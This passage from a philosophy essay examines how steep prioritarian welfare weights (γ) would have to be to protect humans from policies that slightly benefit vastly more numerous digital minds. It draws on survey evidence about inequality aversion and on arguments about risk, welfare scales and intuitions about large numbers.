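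The slider may have kept the estimates down. A respondent with a γ of 5.66 would have had to set the last step at about 0.02 out of 100, which is hard to distinguish from zero, and the main analysis leaves out zeros. But only 353 of roughly 14,500 answers were zeros, so few people can have held such a view. A more serious limitation here is that Layard and Oparina did not ask about steps below 2, because so few people in Britain are that dissatisfied. If 100 in the standard case corresponds to 10 on their scale, the humans fall from 5 to 1. At γ = 2, more than half of the weighted loss comes from the drop from 2 to 1, which the survey did not cover.

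Gambles produce much higher values. In *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025) gave 300 British participants descriptions of five lives, whose median ratings were 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2. Participants then imagined being policymakers choosing between a policy that gave everybody the same middling life and one that gave some people a better life and the rest a worse one. The policy would affect them too, but they didn't know whether they would gain or lose. The chance of the worse life started at 1 in 2 and was lowered until the participant accepted the unequal policy. In all three choices that did not involve death, the median participant refused at 1 in 5 and accepted at 1 in 10. This implies that falling one step among the five lives matters about six times as much as rising one.

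Layard and Oparina compare the two studies by setting the value of raising someone from 2 to 4 at 100. Raising someone from 8 to 10 is then worth more than 50 in their own survey, but only between about 2 and 13 in the gambles, depending on how one combines the participants' answers. On an Atkinson function, 13 corresponds to a γ of about 1.8 and 2 to a γ of about 3.3. This range includes the 2.12 that protects humans when digital minds outnumber them a thousand to one, but it is well below the γ they would need at a million to one. Taken separately, the three choices imply a γ of about 3 at the bottom of the scale and about 7 at the top, so no single value fits the answers well.

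Probably not all of this is priority to the worse off, though. When participants made similar choices for themselves in a medical setting, the median participant treated a step down as about twice as important as a step up. People may just be cautious, or the step from 6 down to 4 may be a bigger change in welfare than the step from 6 up to 8, in which case even a utilitarian should count it for more. If the personal choices show how much each step is worth to the person who takes it, then priority over welfare explains only the difference between twice and six times, a factor of roughly three. Cooper and colleagues also point out that people tend to overrate small probabilities, and they found less aversion to inequality when they corrected for this.

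The results provide some evidence of real moral concern. Seventy-three per cent of participants were more averse to inequality in society than to risk in their own lives, and neither attitude was clearly related to their politics.

### Priority over years of healthy life

The highest estimates come from research on health. Robson, Asaria and colleagues (2016), in *Eliciting the Level of Health Inequality Aversion in England*, told members of the public that the richest fifth of the population could expect 74 years in full health and the poorest fifth 62. Respondents then made seven choices between two programmes. The first programme always gave the richest fifth seven more years and the poorest fifth three. The second gave the richest fifth three more years, while the gain to the poorest fifth started at eight and shrank with each choice. The point at which a respondent switched programmes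 determined that person's γ.

The median among the 244 usable responses was 10.95. To see what this means, compare 65 healthy years for the poor and 81 for the rich with 65.5 for the poor and 77 for the rich. These are equally good when

65^(1−γ) + 81^(1−γ) = 65.5^(1−γ) + 77^(1−γ)

and the solution is a γ of about 10.95. So the median respondent thought that half a year for the poorest fifth was worth four years for the richest fifth. Someone with a γ of 2.12 would have wanted almost 2.8 years for the poorest fifth instead.

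I don't think anyone should take a γ of 10.95 at face value. It would protect the humans in the standard case up to about 95 billion digital minds for each human, and neither the respondents nor Robson and colleagues had anything like this in mind. All the levels in the survey lie between 62 and 81, so the richest group has only about a fifth or a quarter more than the poorest. When levels are that close together, only a large γ has much effect.

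The respondents gave a small gain for the poorest fifth about seven times as much weight as the same gain for the richest fifth.

Many curves fit that answer. If we measure each group's healthy years from a baseline of 50 instead of zero, the two groups are at 12 and 24, and a γ of about 2.8 gives the same sevenfold weight. Robson and colleagues also fitted a Kolm-Pollak function to the responses, with a median α of 0.15. If we treat a year of healthy life as one unit of welfare, the humans in the standard case are protected with that α only up to about 5 million digital minds per human. The same responses therefore support break-even ratios that differ by a factor of 18,000, depending on which family of functions we use to extend them.

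Respondents' views also varied a good deal around the median. About half gave the poorest fifth some extra weight but not absolute priority. Another 27 per cent cared so much about equality that they would have given up health gains for the poorest fifth to reduce the gap, which no prioritarian would do. Nearly 16 per cent favoured the richest fifth, and only 3 per cent simply wanted the largest total.

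An earlier English study, which Robson and colleagues cite, gave a value of 28.9. They suggest its face-to-face interviews may have encouraged people to sound more egalitarian, and note that it lacked the video they used to make respondents think more slowly. Comerford et al. (2023), in *Public preferences to trade off gains in total health for health equality*, found that people were less willing to level down when the choice concerned the COVID-19 pandemic than when it was abstract. They conclude that, at least for the pandemic, earlier research had overestimated how much total health the public would give up for equality.

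The next table applies each estimate to the standard case.

| Study | Sample | What people compared | γ | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layard and Oparina | 2,068 UK adults | One-point gains in life satisfaction | 0.48 | 76 |
| Cooper and colleagues | 300 UK adults | Equal and unequal life satisfaction | About 1.8 to 3.3 | About 580 to 8,600 |
| Robson and colleagues | 244 people in England | Healthy years for rich and poor | 10.95 | About 95 billion |

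Only the first two rows concern anything close to overall welfare. Only the first comes from asking people directly how much a gain matters at each level, and it gives the least support to steep weights. One can reasonably defend a γ of 2 by appealing to the gambles, but a γ of 6 is supported only in health, where it comes from comparing groups that are not very far apart.

### People who reject both extremes

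All these estimates assume that some priority function describes what people think. In *The Tyranny Puzzle in Welfare Economics*, Fleurbaey, Cowell and Tungodden (2010) used a questionnaire about income to test the two demands that lead to the impossibility theorem. Their participants included groups from the London School of Economics and the Norwegian School of Economics.

In one scenario, a person with £10,000 a year gains while people with £50,000 each lose £1. Participants who approved of such a change then gave the smallest gain, G, that would justify it. In the other scenario, the person with £10,000 loses £1 while people with £50,000 each gain £100. Participants gave the smallest number of gainers, M, that would justify the loss. About half the participants saw the scenarios in the opposite order.

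A majority rejected both extremes. They would not let tiny gains to many well-off people block a large gain to the poor person, and they would not let a tiny loss to the poor person block large gains to everyone else. As we have seen, nobody can hold both views in a large enough population while also accepting Pigou-Dalton, replication invariance and a ranking without cycles. The answers show how large is large enough. By the earlier formula, the conflict arises at a population of roughly

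N ≈ (M + 1) × G × 100

with G in pounds. Someone who answers £1,000 and 100 people runs into it at about 10 million. Someone who answers £10 and one person runs into it at about 2,000. To avoid it in a population of 8 trillion, a participant who set G at £10,000 would have to insist on about 8 million gainers before the poor person could lose a single pound.

The thresholds varied widely. Among those who rejected both extremes, 23 per cent thought that one gainer was enough, while 36 per cent gave a number more than ten times the median. Asheim has suggested that future people could number 10 million times the present population. A population of that size would bring every one of these participants into conflict.

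Comments suggest that some participants would avoid the conclusion by rejecting one of the other principles. Several objected to transfers from rich to poor because people may have earned their incomes, or because redistribution weakens incentives. One worried that copying a population would create more poor people, which is a reason to reject replication invariance. But the objections to transfers don't concern welfare, and Pigou-Dalton is much harder to reject when the amounts are units of welfare that nobody has earned.

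Using money also makes the first demand look more attractive. One participant gave a utilitarian argument for helping the poor person, that each pound has more marginal utility at a low income. Others called a pound a year barely noticeable. If losing £1 makes no difference to someone's welfare, even a utilitarian can ignore any number of such losses. That reason doesn't apply to the digital minds in the standard case, because each gains a whole unit of welfare.

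### How people treat many small claims

In *How Do People Balance Death against Lesser Burdens?*, Luptakova and Voorhoeve (2023) tested more directly whether people let small benefits add up. They asked 389 people, chosen to represent the UK population, to advise a health system that could fund only one of two programmes. The first would cure people of a fatal disorder. The second would cure people of paraplegia in one scenario and of a mildly uncomfortable nail disease in the other.

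Each programme initially cured 100 people. Those who chose to save lives then said how many people the other programme would have to cure to be equally worth funding. They could give a number up to the population the health system served, say that there was some number but they didn't know it, or say that no number was large enough.

Luptakova and Voorhoeve were surprised that 44 per cent of respondents did not always favour the more severe condition, even when each programme cured the same number of people. Among those who did, more than half (at least 28 per cent of the whole sample) gave answers that fit limited aggregation. Only a fifth (about 11 per cent of the whole sample) gave answers that fit unlimited aggregation, as a utilitarian or an ordinary prioritarian would. No value of γ, however high, fits the answers of respondents who let some number of paraplegia cures outweigh a life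 but no number of nail cures.

Luptakova and Voorhoeve report a similar pattern in older research. In a 1996 study of 42 students, 40 per cent thought that no number of cures for a nearly harmless cyst could match saving ten lives, but only 5 per cent said the same when the alternative was curing debilitating headaches. In an American study of 827 people, 40 per cent would cure ten people of quadriplegia rather than any number of people, up to a million, of paralysis in one foot. When asked whether any number at all would change their minds, 59 per cent of them said no. The rest may have accepted aggregation but with a very high break-even ratio, which is roughly the position of a prioritarian with a γ of 6.

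Wording has a large effect on these answers. In related American research, 43 per cent of people refused to put the more severe condition first when asked which group would benefit more. The share fell to 12 per cent when the researchers reminded people that the other group would go untreated.

Health authorities also disagree about aggregation. A Norwegian committee proposed counting a year of healthy life three times as much for patients with a large health burden as for those with a small one. Luptakova and Voorhoeve calculate that about 3,000 cases of a very mild chronic ailment would then outweigh the death of one 20-year-old. The Netherlands instead disregards burdens that take away less than a tenth of a healthy year per year when the money could save lives. The Norwegian weights are much too weak to protect humans in the standard case, where humans' losses must count 25 times as much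 if digital minds outnumber them a thousand to one. A rule like the Dutch one would protect humans at any ratio if it treated a gain of one unit as too small to count.

Some experimental evidence also supports the earlier suspicion that people resist aggregation because they barely respond to large numbers. In *One, Two, Many*, Schumacher, Kesternich and colleagues (2017) ran experiments in which one person decided whether to provide a benefit that imposed a cost on each member of a group, whose size varied. Many participants provided the benefit, to themselves or to someone else, even when the group was so large that the total cost far exceeded the benefit. According to Goethe University Frankfurt's summary of the research, *One, two, many* (2016), up to two thirds of people gave similar weight to small and large groups.

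The habit that makes people as willing to impose a small burden on a thousand others as on ten could also explain why they won't sacrifice one person for many others. The Dutch rule and the theory behind limited aggregation don't depend on this habit, but the survey evidence supporting them might depend on it.

### Whose answers count

Even perfect measurements of opinion would not show which γ is right. Luptakova and Voorhoeve still give two reasons to take public judgements seriously. First, under the method of reflective equilibrium, we adjust our principles and our judgements about cases until they fit together, so a confident judgement about a case is some evidence against a principle that contradicts it. Second, institutions that spend public money need the public to find their decisions reasonable.

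Neither reason applies easily to digital minds. The judgements in these surveys are about humans in one country who differ by a few points of satisfaction or a few years of health. People may feel much less confident judging cases that involve beings a thousand times as numerous. Legitimacy also depends on who belongs to the public. Layard and Oparina use the median answer partly because they think the median voter's view should be decisive, but their sample includes only humans.

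They also found that people who are satisfied with their own lives give less priority to the worse off. The estimated γ is about 0.5 among people who rate their lives at 7 or below, and 0.14 among those at 10. If digital minds at welfare 100 shared the views of the most satisfied humans, they would favour a γ at which only 48 digital minds per human are enough to justify the policy in the standard case. With a thousand digital minds per human, the median voter would be a digital mind.

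## Whether such steep weights can be justified independently

If surveys cannot settle γ, philosophers' arguments for prioritarianism do not settle it either, because each supports concavity without establishing how much there should be. A value of γ that did follow from them would be justified independently of any wish to protect humans from digital minds, since they concern ordinary conflicts between people.

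### What the arguments for priority leave open

In *Equality and Priority*, Parfit (1997) appeals to urgency, starting from Nagel's remark that it is more urgent to help the child who is worse off. Utilitarians also tend to favour badly off people, because such people are often easier to help, but prioritarians favour them even when we can help them less. Parfit thinks there may be no precise answer to how large a benefit to the better off would outweigh this priority, though in many cases the answer would be clear.

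The cases Parfit discusses constrain γ only loosely, because they set a minimum but no maximum. In one, humanity is divided into two halves that do not know of each other, and a prioritarian needs a γ above 0.58 to prefer everyone at 145 to half at 100 and half at 200. Choosing the city for Nagel's two children requires a γ above 1.88. Parfit also mentions that a moderate egalitarian might prefer everyone at 100 to half at 70 and half at 200. A prioritarian who agreed would need a γ above about 2.3, which would protect the humans in the standard case up to about 1,400 digital minds per human. Someone with a γ of 60 would also accept all three judgements.

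In *Justice, Claims and Prioritarianism*, Adler (2016) argues from claims, which he defines as relations between a person and two outcomes. People have a claim to whichever outcome is better for them, and no claim if they are equally well off in both. Suppose Iris is at 80 and Juan is at 40, and we could move ten units from her to him. Both have ten units at stake, so the size of the benefit cannot make either claim stronger. If a person's level makes any difference, Juan must have the stronger claim, which is what Pigou-Dalton requires.

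Now suppose that Iris would lose 20 units for Juan to gain ten. Iris has more at stake but Juan is worse off, so we need to know how to weigh the size of a gain or loss against how badly off the person is. Under Atkinson weights, Juan's claim outweighs Iris's if γ is above about 1.58, but the idea of a claim doesn't determine whether γ is that high. Adler acknowledges that the claims framework leads to prioritarianism only if we add further axioms. Without them, it is also compatible with leximin.

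According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Holtug gives moral value to compound states of affairs, each consisting of a benefit and the recipient's welfare level, and this value is greater the larger the benefit and the lower the level. This explains why a rise from 10 to 11 is worth more than a rise from 100 to 101, but not how much more. Holtug's account fits equally well with a γ of 0.1, which makes a small benefit at 10 count about 1.26 times as much as one at 100, and a γ of 6, which makes it count a million times as much.

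Egalitarians face the same gap, because someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself still has to decide how bad it is. The encyclopedia describes a theorem by which we can rewrite any prioritarian ranking as total welfare minus a penalty for inequality. For one person at 10 and another at 100, the penalty would be about 74 of their combined 110 units at γ = 2 and about 87 at γ = 6.

The intuition that the worse off have priority may not require a priority function. Buchak argues in *Relative Priority* that people's welfare matters more because they are worse off than others, whatever their absolute level. This leads to weights that depend on rank and have no γ.

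### Attitudes to risk

A more promising way to find a number is to ask how cautious people should be with their own welfare. The economist John Harsanyi proposed that we judge a distribution as if we had an equal chance of being anyone in it. Under expected utility theory, we should then rank distributions by the average of h(w), where w is a person's welfare and h describes how we ought to value gambles over our own welfare. Harsanyi took h to be a straight line, so that a sensible person maximises expected welfare, and arrived at utilitarianism.

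If we drop that assumption, h can be concave. A chance of losing ten units then counts for more than an equal chance of gaining ten, and ranking distributions by the average of h(w) is the same as ranking them by a prioritarian sum with g = h. Harsanyi also proved a theorem that reaches the same conclusion without requiring us to imagine being someone else. It assumes that we should rank risky policies by their expected moral value, and that a policy is better if it gives everyone better prospects. These assumptions imply that moral value must be a sum of the functions that describe individuals' attitudes to risk.

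Either argument would let us read γ off a gamble. The next table shows how cautious a person with a given γ would be.

| γ | Welfare for certain that is worth as much as an even chance of 10 or 100 | Greatest risk of falling from 50 to 10 worth taking for a chance to rise to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55 | 1 in 1.8 |
| 1 | 32 | 1 in 3.3 |
| 2 | 18 | 1 in 9 |
| 6 | 11.5 | 1 in 3,200 |
| 13 | 10.6 | 1 in 240 million |

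A γ of 2 is cautious, but people do show this much caution. In the study by Cooper and colleagues, the median participant treated a step down in their own life as about twice as important as a step up. For steps from 6 down to 4 and from 6 up to 8, a γ of 2 makes the step down exactly twice as important, while a γ of 6 makes it more than eight times as important.

A γ of 6 is hard to defend as prudence. If the better outcome of the even gamble were a trillion instead of 100, the gamble would still be worth only about 11.5. A patient at 50 would have to refuse a treatment that doubles the welfare of 999 patients in 1,000 and leaves the other at 10. Some people are that cautious, but few of us would recommend such caution to a friend.

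Behind Harsanyi's veil, with a trillion digital minds for each human, the policy in the standard case offers an almost certain gain of one unit and a one-in-a-trillion chance of being a human who falls to 10. Rejecting it requires a γ of 12. People routinely run much greater risks for small conveniences, so anyone who bases γ on attitudes to risk should expect to accept swamping at that ratio.

There are good reasons not to let them determine it. The encyclopedia also presents an argument by Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve, who imagine that Anandi is equally likely to develop a severe or a slight impairment, and that we have to choose a treatment before we know which.

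| | If the impairment is severe | If the impairment is slight | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat for the severe impairment | 4 | 7 | 5.5 |
| Treat for the slight impairment | 2 | 10 | 6 |

If g is the square root, treating for the severe impairment has the higher expected prioritarian value. Otsuka and Voorhoeve think we should treat for the slight one, because that is better for Anandi and nobody else is involved. They then replace Anandi's two possible futures with two people. Bernard will certainly have the severe impairment and Chimwala the slight one, at the same welfare levels as before. Bernard is worse off than Chimwala and their claims conflict, which gives us a reason to favour him that did not exist in Anandi's case.

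If Otsuka and Voorhoeve are right, priority between people should be stronger than caution within one life, and the table gives only a minimum for γ. Adler and Holtug (2019), in *Prioritarianism*, suggest the reply that prioritarianism resolves conflicts between people and does not apply to Anandi. This answers the objection, but it also means that we cannot infer anything about γ from gambles with one's own welfare.

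A γ steeper than prudence supports can lead a prioritarian to choose policies that worsen everyone's prospects. Suppose that Carlie and Dave each have an even chance of 80 or 20, and that whenever one gets 80 the other gets 20. Each has an expected welfare of 50. If maximising expected welfare is prudent, both would prefer this gamble to any certain level below 50. But one of them is sure to end up badly off, so a prioritarian who maximises the expected moral total would rather give both the same level for certain, as long as it is above 32 with γ = 2, or above 23 with γ = 6. With γ = 6, such a prioritarian can therefore prefer a policy that cuts everyone's expected welfare by more than half. A rule that satisfies Pigou-Dalton can avoid choosing policies that worsen everyone's prospects, but only by sometimes preferring a policy whose outcome is certain to be worse by the rule's own standard.

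Digital minds raise a further difficulty for the appeal to risk. In Harsanyi's theorem, the utilities being summed reflect each individual's own attitude to gambles. Designers could presumably make a digital mind as cautious or as reckless as they liked, and it would be strange if that choice changed how much a gain in its welfare mattered.

### Which scale is γ measured on?

The discussion so far has assumed that we know what the welfare numbers mean. The philosopher John Broome has long questioned whether prioritarians are entitled to assume this. We can use the priority function for γ = 2 to define a new scale, on which a person with welfare w scores 150 − 5,000/w. The constants keep 50 and 100 unchanged.

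| | Original scale | New scale |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 50 to 10 | 50 to −350 |
| Digital minds | 100 to 101 | 100 to 100.5 |

Adding up the new numbers without weights gives a break-even ratio of 808, exactly what prioritarianism gives at γ = 2 on the original scale, and the two methods also agree in every other comparison. So if the new numbers are the true measure of welfare, the supposed prioritarian is a utilitarian who first measured welfare on the wrong scale. For this reason, Broome (2015), in *Equality versus Priority*, questions whether prioritarianism is intelligible.

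Prioritarians can reply that the two scales disagree about welfare itself. On the first, a human who falls from 50 to 10 loses 40 times as much as a digital mind gains, and on the second, 808 times as much. As Nebel notes, no unit of welfare is special, any more than a unit of length is, but changing the unit, say from metres to feet, does not change the ratio between two differences. The scales therefore differ in more than their units, so they cannot both be right, and an account of welfare should tell us which one is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the condition that we settle this account first, on its own merits, rather than adjusting it to fit a moral ranking.

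That reply shows that prioritarianism can differ from utilitarianism, but prioritarians still have to fix the scale. Until they do, the claim that γ is 6 has no definite meaning. Suppose we have been using w, and a better account of welfare gives 10 times the square root of w. Levels of 10, 50 and 100 become about 32, 71 and 100. To keep every ranking the same, someone with a γ of 2 on the old scale must now have a γ of 3, and someone with a γ of 6 must have a γ of 11. A utilitarian on the old scale would need a γ of −1, which gives priority to the better off. Two people using different scales could therefore agree about every policy while reporting very different values of γ. They could also report the same value and disagree about whether to harm the humans.

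Parfit stipulates that each unit is a roughly equal benefit at any level, but this doesn't show how to find such a scale. One common practice, which Nebel and Stefansson describe, is to let a unit stand for some period of life at a given quality, such as a year of very happy life. Another is to infer the scale from how people rank gambles, which yields von Neumann–Morgenstern utility.

The argument from risk depends on how we define the welfare scale. If we define it by gambles, a sensible person maximises expected welfare by definition, so h is a straight line and attitudes to risk can't support any concavity. Any priority to the worse off would then need a different justification. If we define the scale by years of happy life, or treat amounts of welfare as basic facts, h can be concave and the table of gambles is informative. We can therefore use attitudes to risk to fix the scale or to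 fix γ, but not both. Greaves argues in *Antiprioritarianism* (2015) that prioritarians who take amounts of welfare as basic hold an entirely distinct theory from those who use von Neumann–Morgenstern utility. An argument for a γ of 2 in one of these theories is therefore no evidence for a γ of 2 in the other.

For digital minds, it is harder to avoid choosing between a scale based on years and one based on gambles. If we count subjective time, a scale based on years would assign a mind that runs a thousand times faster than ours a thousand times as much welfare per calendar year, but a scale based on gambles doesn't have this consequence. The standard case assumes that some common scale exists, but doesn't specify which of these it is.

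### Is it ad hoc to choose γ to protect humans?

Suppose the scale is fixed. Someone who picks a γ of 5.66 because there are a million digital minds per human would have picked 2.12 if there had been a thousand. This looks like adjusting the theory to get the answer they want.

If γ changes with the population, the rule breaks Separability. A hospital might have to choose between raising one human patient's welfare from 40 to 41 and raising another's from 80 to 90. At γ = 2.12, the second patient should get the treatment, because a gain of about 4.5 units is enough to outweigh the first patient's gain of one. At γ = 5.66, the first patient should get it. So if the number of digital minds per human rose from a thousand to a million, the hospital would have to treat a different patient, although the treatment affects no digital mind. Adler finds it hard to see why the welfare of unaffected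 people should alter the strength of anyone's claim.

The philosopher Larry Temkin thinks we can give up Separability in some cases. In an example the encyclopedia reports, space travellers can divert a mineral-rich asteroid towards a planet whose inhabitants would benefit from it. Temkin believes the travellers should be willing to sacrifice more to do this if the inhabitants are worse off than everyone else in the universe than if they are better off, even though the inhabitants' level of well-being and the benefit to them are the same in both cases. If he is right, it is because of how the inhabitants compare with others. But in the hospital example, only the number of bystanders changes. The two patients' positions relative to each other stay the same, and both were already worse off than the digital minds.

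A fixed γ avoids this problem, but its consequences for humans are there from the start. At γ = 6, a very small benefit at 40 counts 64 times as much as one at 80. For larger benefits the priority is more extreme, because there is a limit to how much moral value further gains to someone at 80 can add. Raising one human from 40 to 41 adds more than 3.7 times that limit, so it outweighs any improvement, however large, in the lives of three people who start at 80. Even a rise from 40 to 40.3 outweighs any improvement for one of them. At γ = 2, by contrast, a gain of a little over four units for the person at 80 outweighs the rise from 40 to 41.

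Anyone who adopts a γ of 6 should be willing to use it to run hospitals and schools, even where there are no digital minds. They should also be willing to keep it if digital minds turn out to be worse off than humans, even though the same weights would then favour sacrificing humans.

### Letting verdicts guide the choice

We may consult our verdicts on cases when we choose γ, since the general arguments give no number and it is hard to see what else prioritarians could use. The conflict between humans and digital minds is one such case, and we may count it as evidence just as we count Nagel's two children. The choice becomes ad hoc only if we refuse to let other cases count against it. An Atkinson function has a single parameter, so a few judgements are enough to test it properly.

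Nebel and Stefansson show how demanding that test is, starting from preferences that seem modest. For example, you might reasonably prefer two people at 100 to one at 99.05 and one at 101, because the second distribution is less equal and its total is only a twentieth of a unit larger. With an Atkinson function, this preference requires a γ above about 5.26, which in the standard case would protect humans up to at least 440,000 digital minds per human. Steep weights therefore have some support from a case that doesn't involve digital minds.

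This preference has a troubling implication. Nebel and Stefansson prove that, if the ranking does not depend on the unit of welfare, you must also prefer everyone at 100 to half the population at 80 and the other half at any level, however high. Even if half the population gained a billion units each, that could not make up for the other half losing 20 each. The reason is that giving priority to the worse off over tiny differences makes the marginal weight fall so fast that gains at higher levels soon count for almost nothing. At γ = 6, even a fall from 100 to 87 for half the population would outweigh any gain for the rest.

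Most of us would reject that, and rejecting it puts an upper limit on γ:

| Judgement | γ required | Protection in the standard case |
|---|---|---|
| Two people at 100 are better than one at 99.05 and one at 101 | Above 5.26 | At least 440,000 digital minds per human |
| Some gain to one person could justify another's fall from 100 to 80 | Below 4.11 | At most 42,000 |
| Some gain to one person could justify another's fall from 100 to 50 | Below 2 | At most 808 |

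The last row matters most for the standard case. Someone who thinks that a large enough gain to one person could justify halving another's welfare from 100 to 50 cannot use an Atkinson function to protect the humans when digital minds outnumber them a thousand to one. That judgement concerns only two people, but it does involve a very large gain, and those who find such gains hard to imagine may want to keep a γ slightly above 2.

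Nebel and Stefansson would give up one of these judgements only as a last resort, and they lean towards abandoning the additive formula if utilitarianism is false. I think a prioritarian who keeps the formula would do best to drop the preference in the first row, because it depends on a difference of a twentieth of a unit, which we can hardly perceive, whereas the others concern losses that anyone would notice.

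### Whether intuitions about trillions deserve trust

Swamping may be the correct result, although the discussion so far assumes that it should be avoided. One argument for accepting it starts from a principle about two-person cases, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Difference Comparison. According to this principle, if one person would gain from a change, another would lose, and nobody else is affected, the better outcome is the one that favours whoever has more at stake. Any welfarist ranking that satisfies the principle must be utilitarian, and under utilitarianism 40 digital minds per human are enough to balance the losses in the standard case. Someone who finds Difference Comparison more convincing than Pigou-Dalton therefore has a reason to accept swamping that doesn't depend on intuitions about trillions of minds.

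Other philosophers attack those intuitions directly. In *Weighing Lives* (2004), Broome argues that we have no reason to trust anyone's intuitions about very large numbers, since even excellent philosophers cannot grasp tens of billions of people. Michael Huemer's *In Defence of Repugnance* (2008) makes a similar case about the separate question of whether a vast population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller, happier one. Huemer argues that a billion lives feel much like a million to us, that we underestimate how much small quantities add up to, and that we tend to picture ourselves in the happier population.

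That last bias is a particular worry because everyone who has judged the standard case so far is human. We can test for it by swapping the groups. Suppose a policy would lower 8 billion digital minds from 50 to 10 in order to raise each of 8 trillion humans from 100 to 101. Anyone who finds this policy more acceptable than the original is responding to who the victims are. No priority function can justify that response, because all priority functions satisfy Anonymity.

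Alastair Norcross argues in *Comparing Harms* (1997) that we already accept trades of this kind. A much lower speed limit would save lives, but we don't impose one because it would inconvenience a great many drivers. Norcross also appeals to transitivity. Suppose that for any harm to one person, a harm half as large to each of a thousand others would be worse. Then it would be worse for a thousand people to lose 20 units each than for one person to lose 40, and worse still for a million to lose 10 each. After five steps, a thousand trillion people lose 1.25 units each. To deny that this is worse than the single loss of 40, we have to say at which step a thousand times as many victims no longer make up for halving the harm.

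The best reply to the doubts about large numbers comes from Scanlon's case of Jones in the transmitter room. Someone who refuses to leave Jones there may be comparing his hour of agony with what each viewer would miss. That comparison is the same for ten viewers as for a hundred million, so the refusal need not come from a failure to imagine so many people. The case also answers part of the charge of bias, because Jones and the viewers are all human.

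Temkin's examples don't even involve a conflict between people. In one, a person who lives a very long time could suffer either two years of torture or some extra mosquito bites every month. Temkin thinks the bites are better, however long the life. Yet we can get from the torture to the bites by small steps like those in Norcross's argument, each of which exchanges some intensity for a much longer duration and seems to make things worse. Temkin concludes that we should take seriously the possibility that "better than" is not transitive. Adler, like many others, finds transitivity compelling and assumes it.

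Distrust of our intuitions about numbers casts doubt on a γ of 0.5 as much as on a γ of 6. Nebel and Stefansson do not see how any particular degree of priority could be justified if we cannot trust our reactions to trades between quantities of welfare. If we distrust only our intuitions about huge populations, we can still rely on our judgements about two-person cases, which favour a moderate γ. But extending a formula from two people to 8 trillion is a large step, and no one has been able to check it except against the disputed intuitions.

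Even if Scanlon and Temkin are right about swamping, they give us no reason to raise γ. As Fleurbaey and colleagues point out, Scanlon would help Jones whether or not Jones is the worst off, so priority to the worse off cannot explain the judgement. Someone persuaded by these replies should look for a rule that compares people one at a time, or give up transitivity, instead of making the weights steeper.
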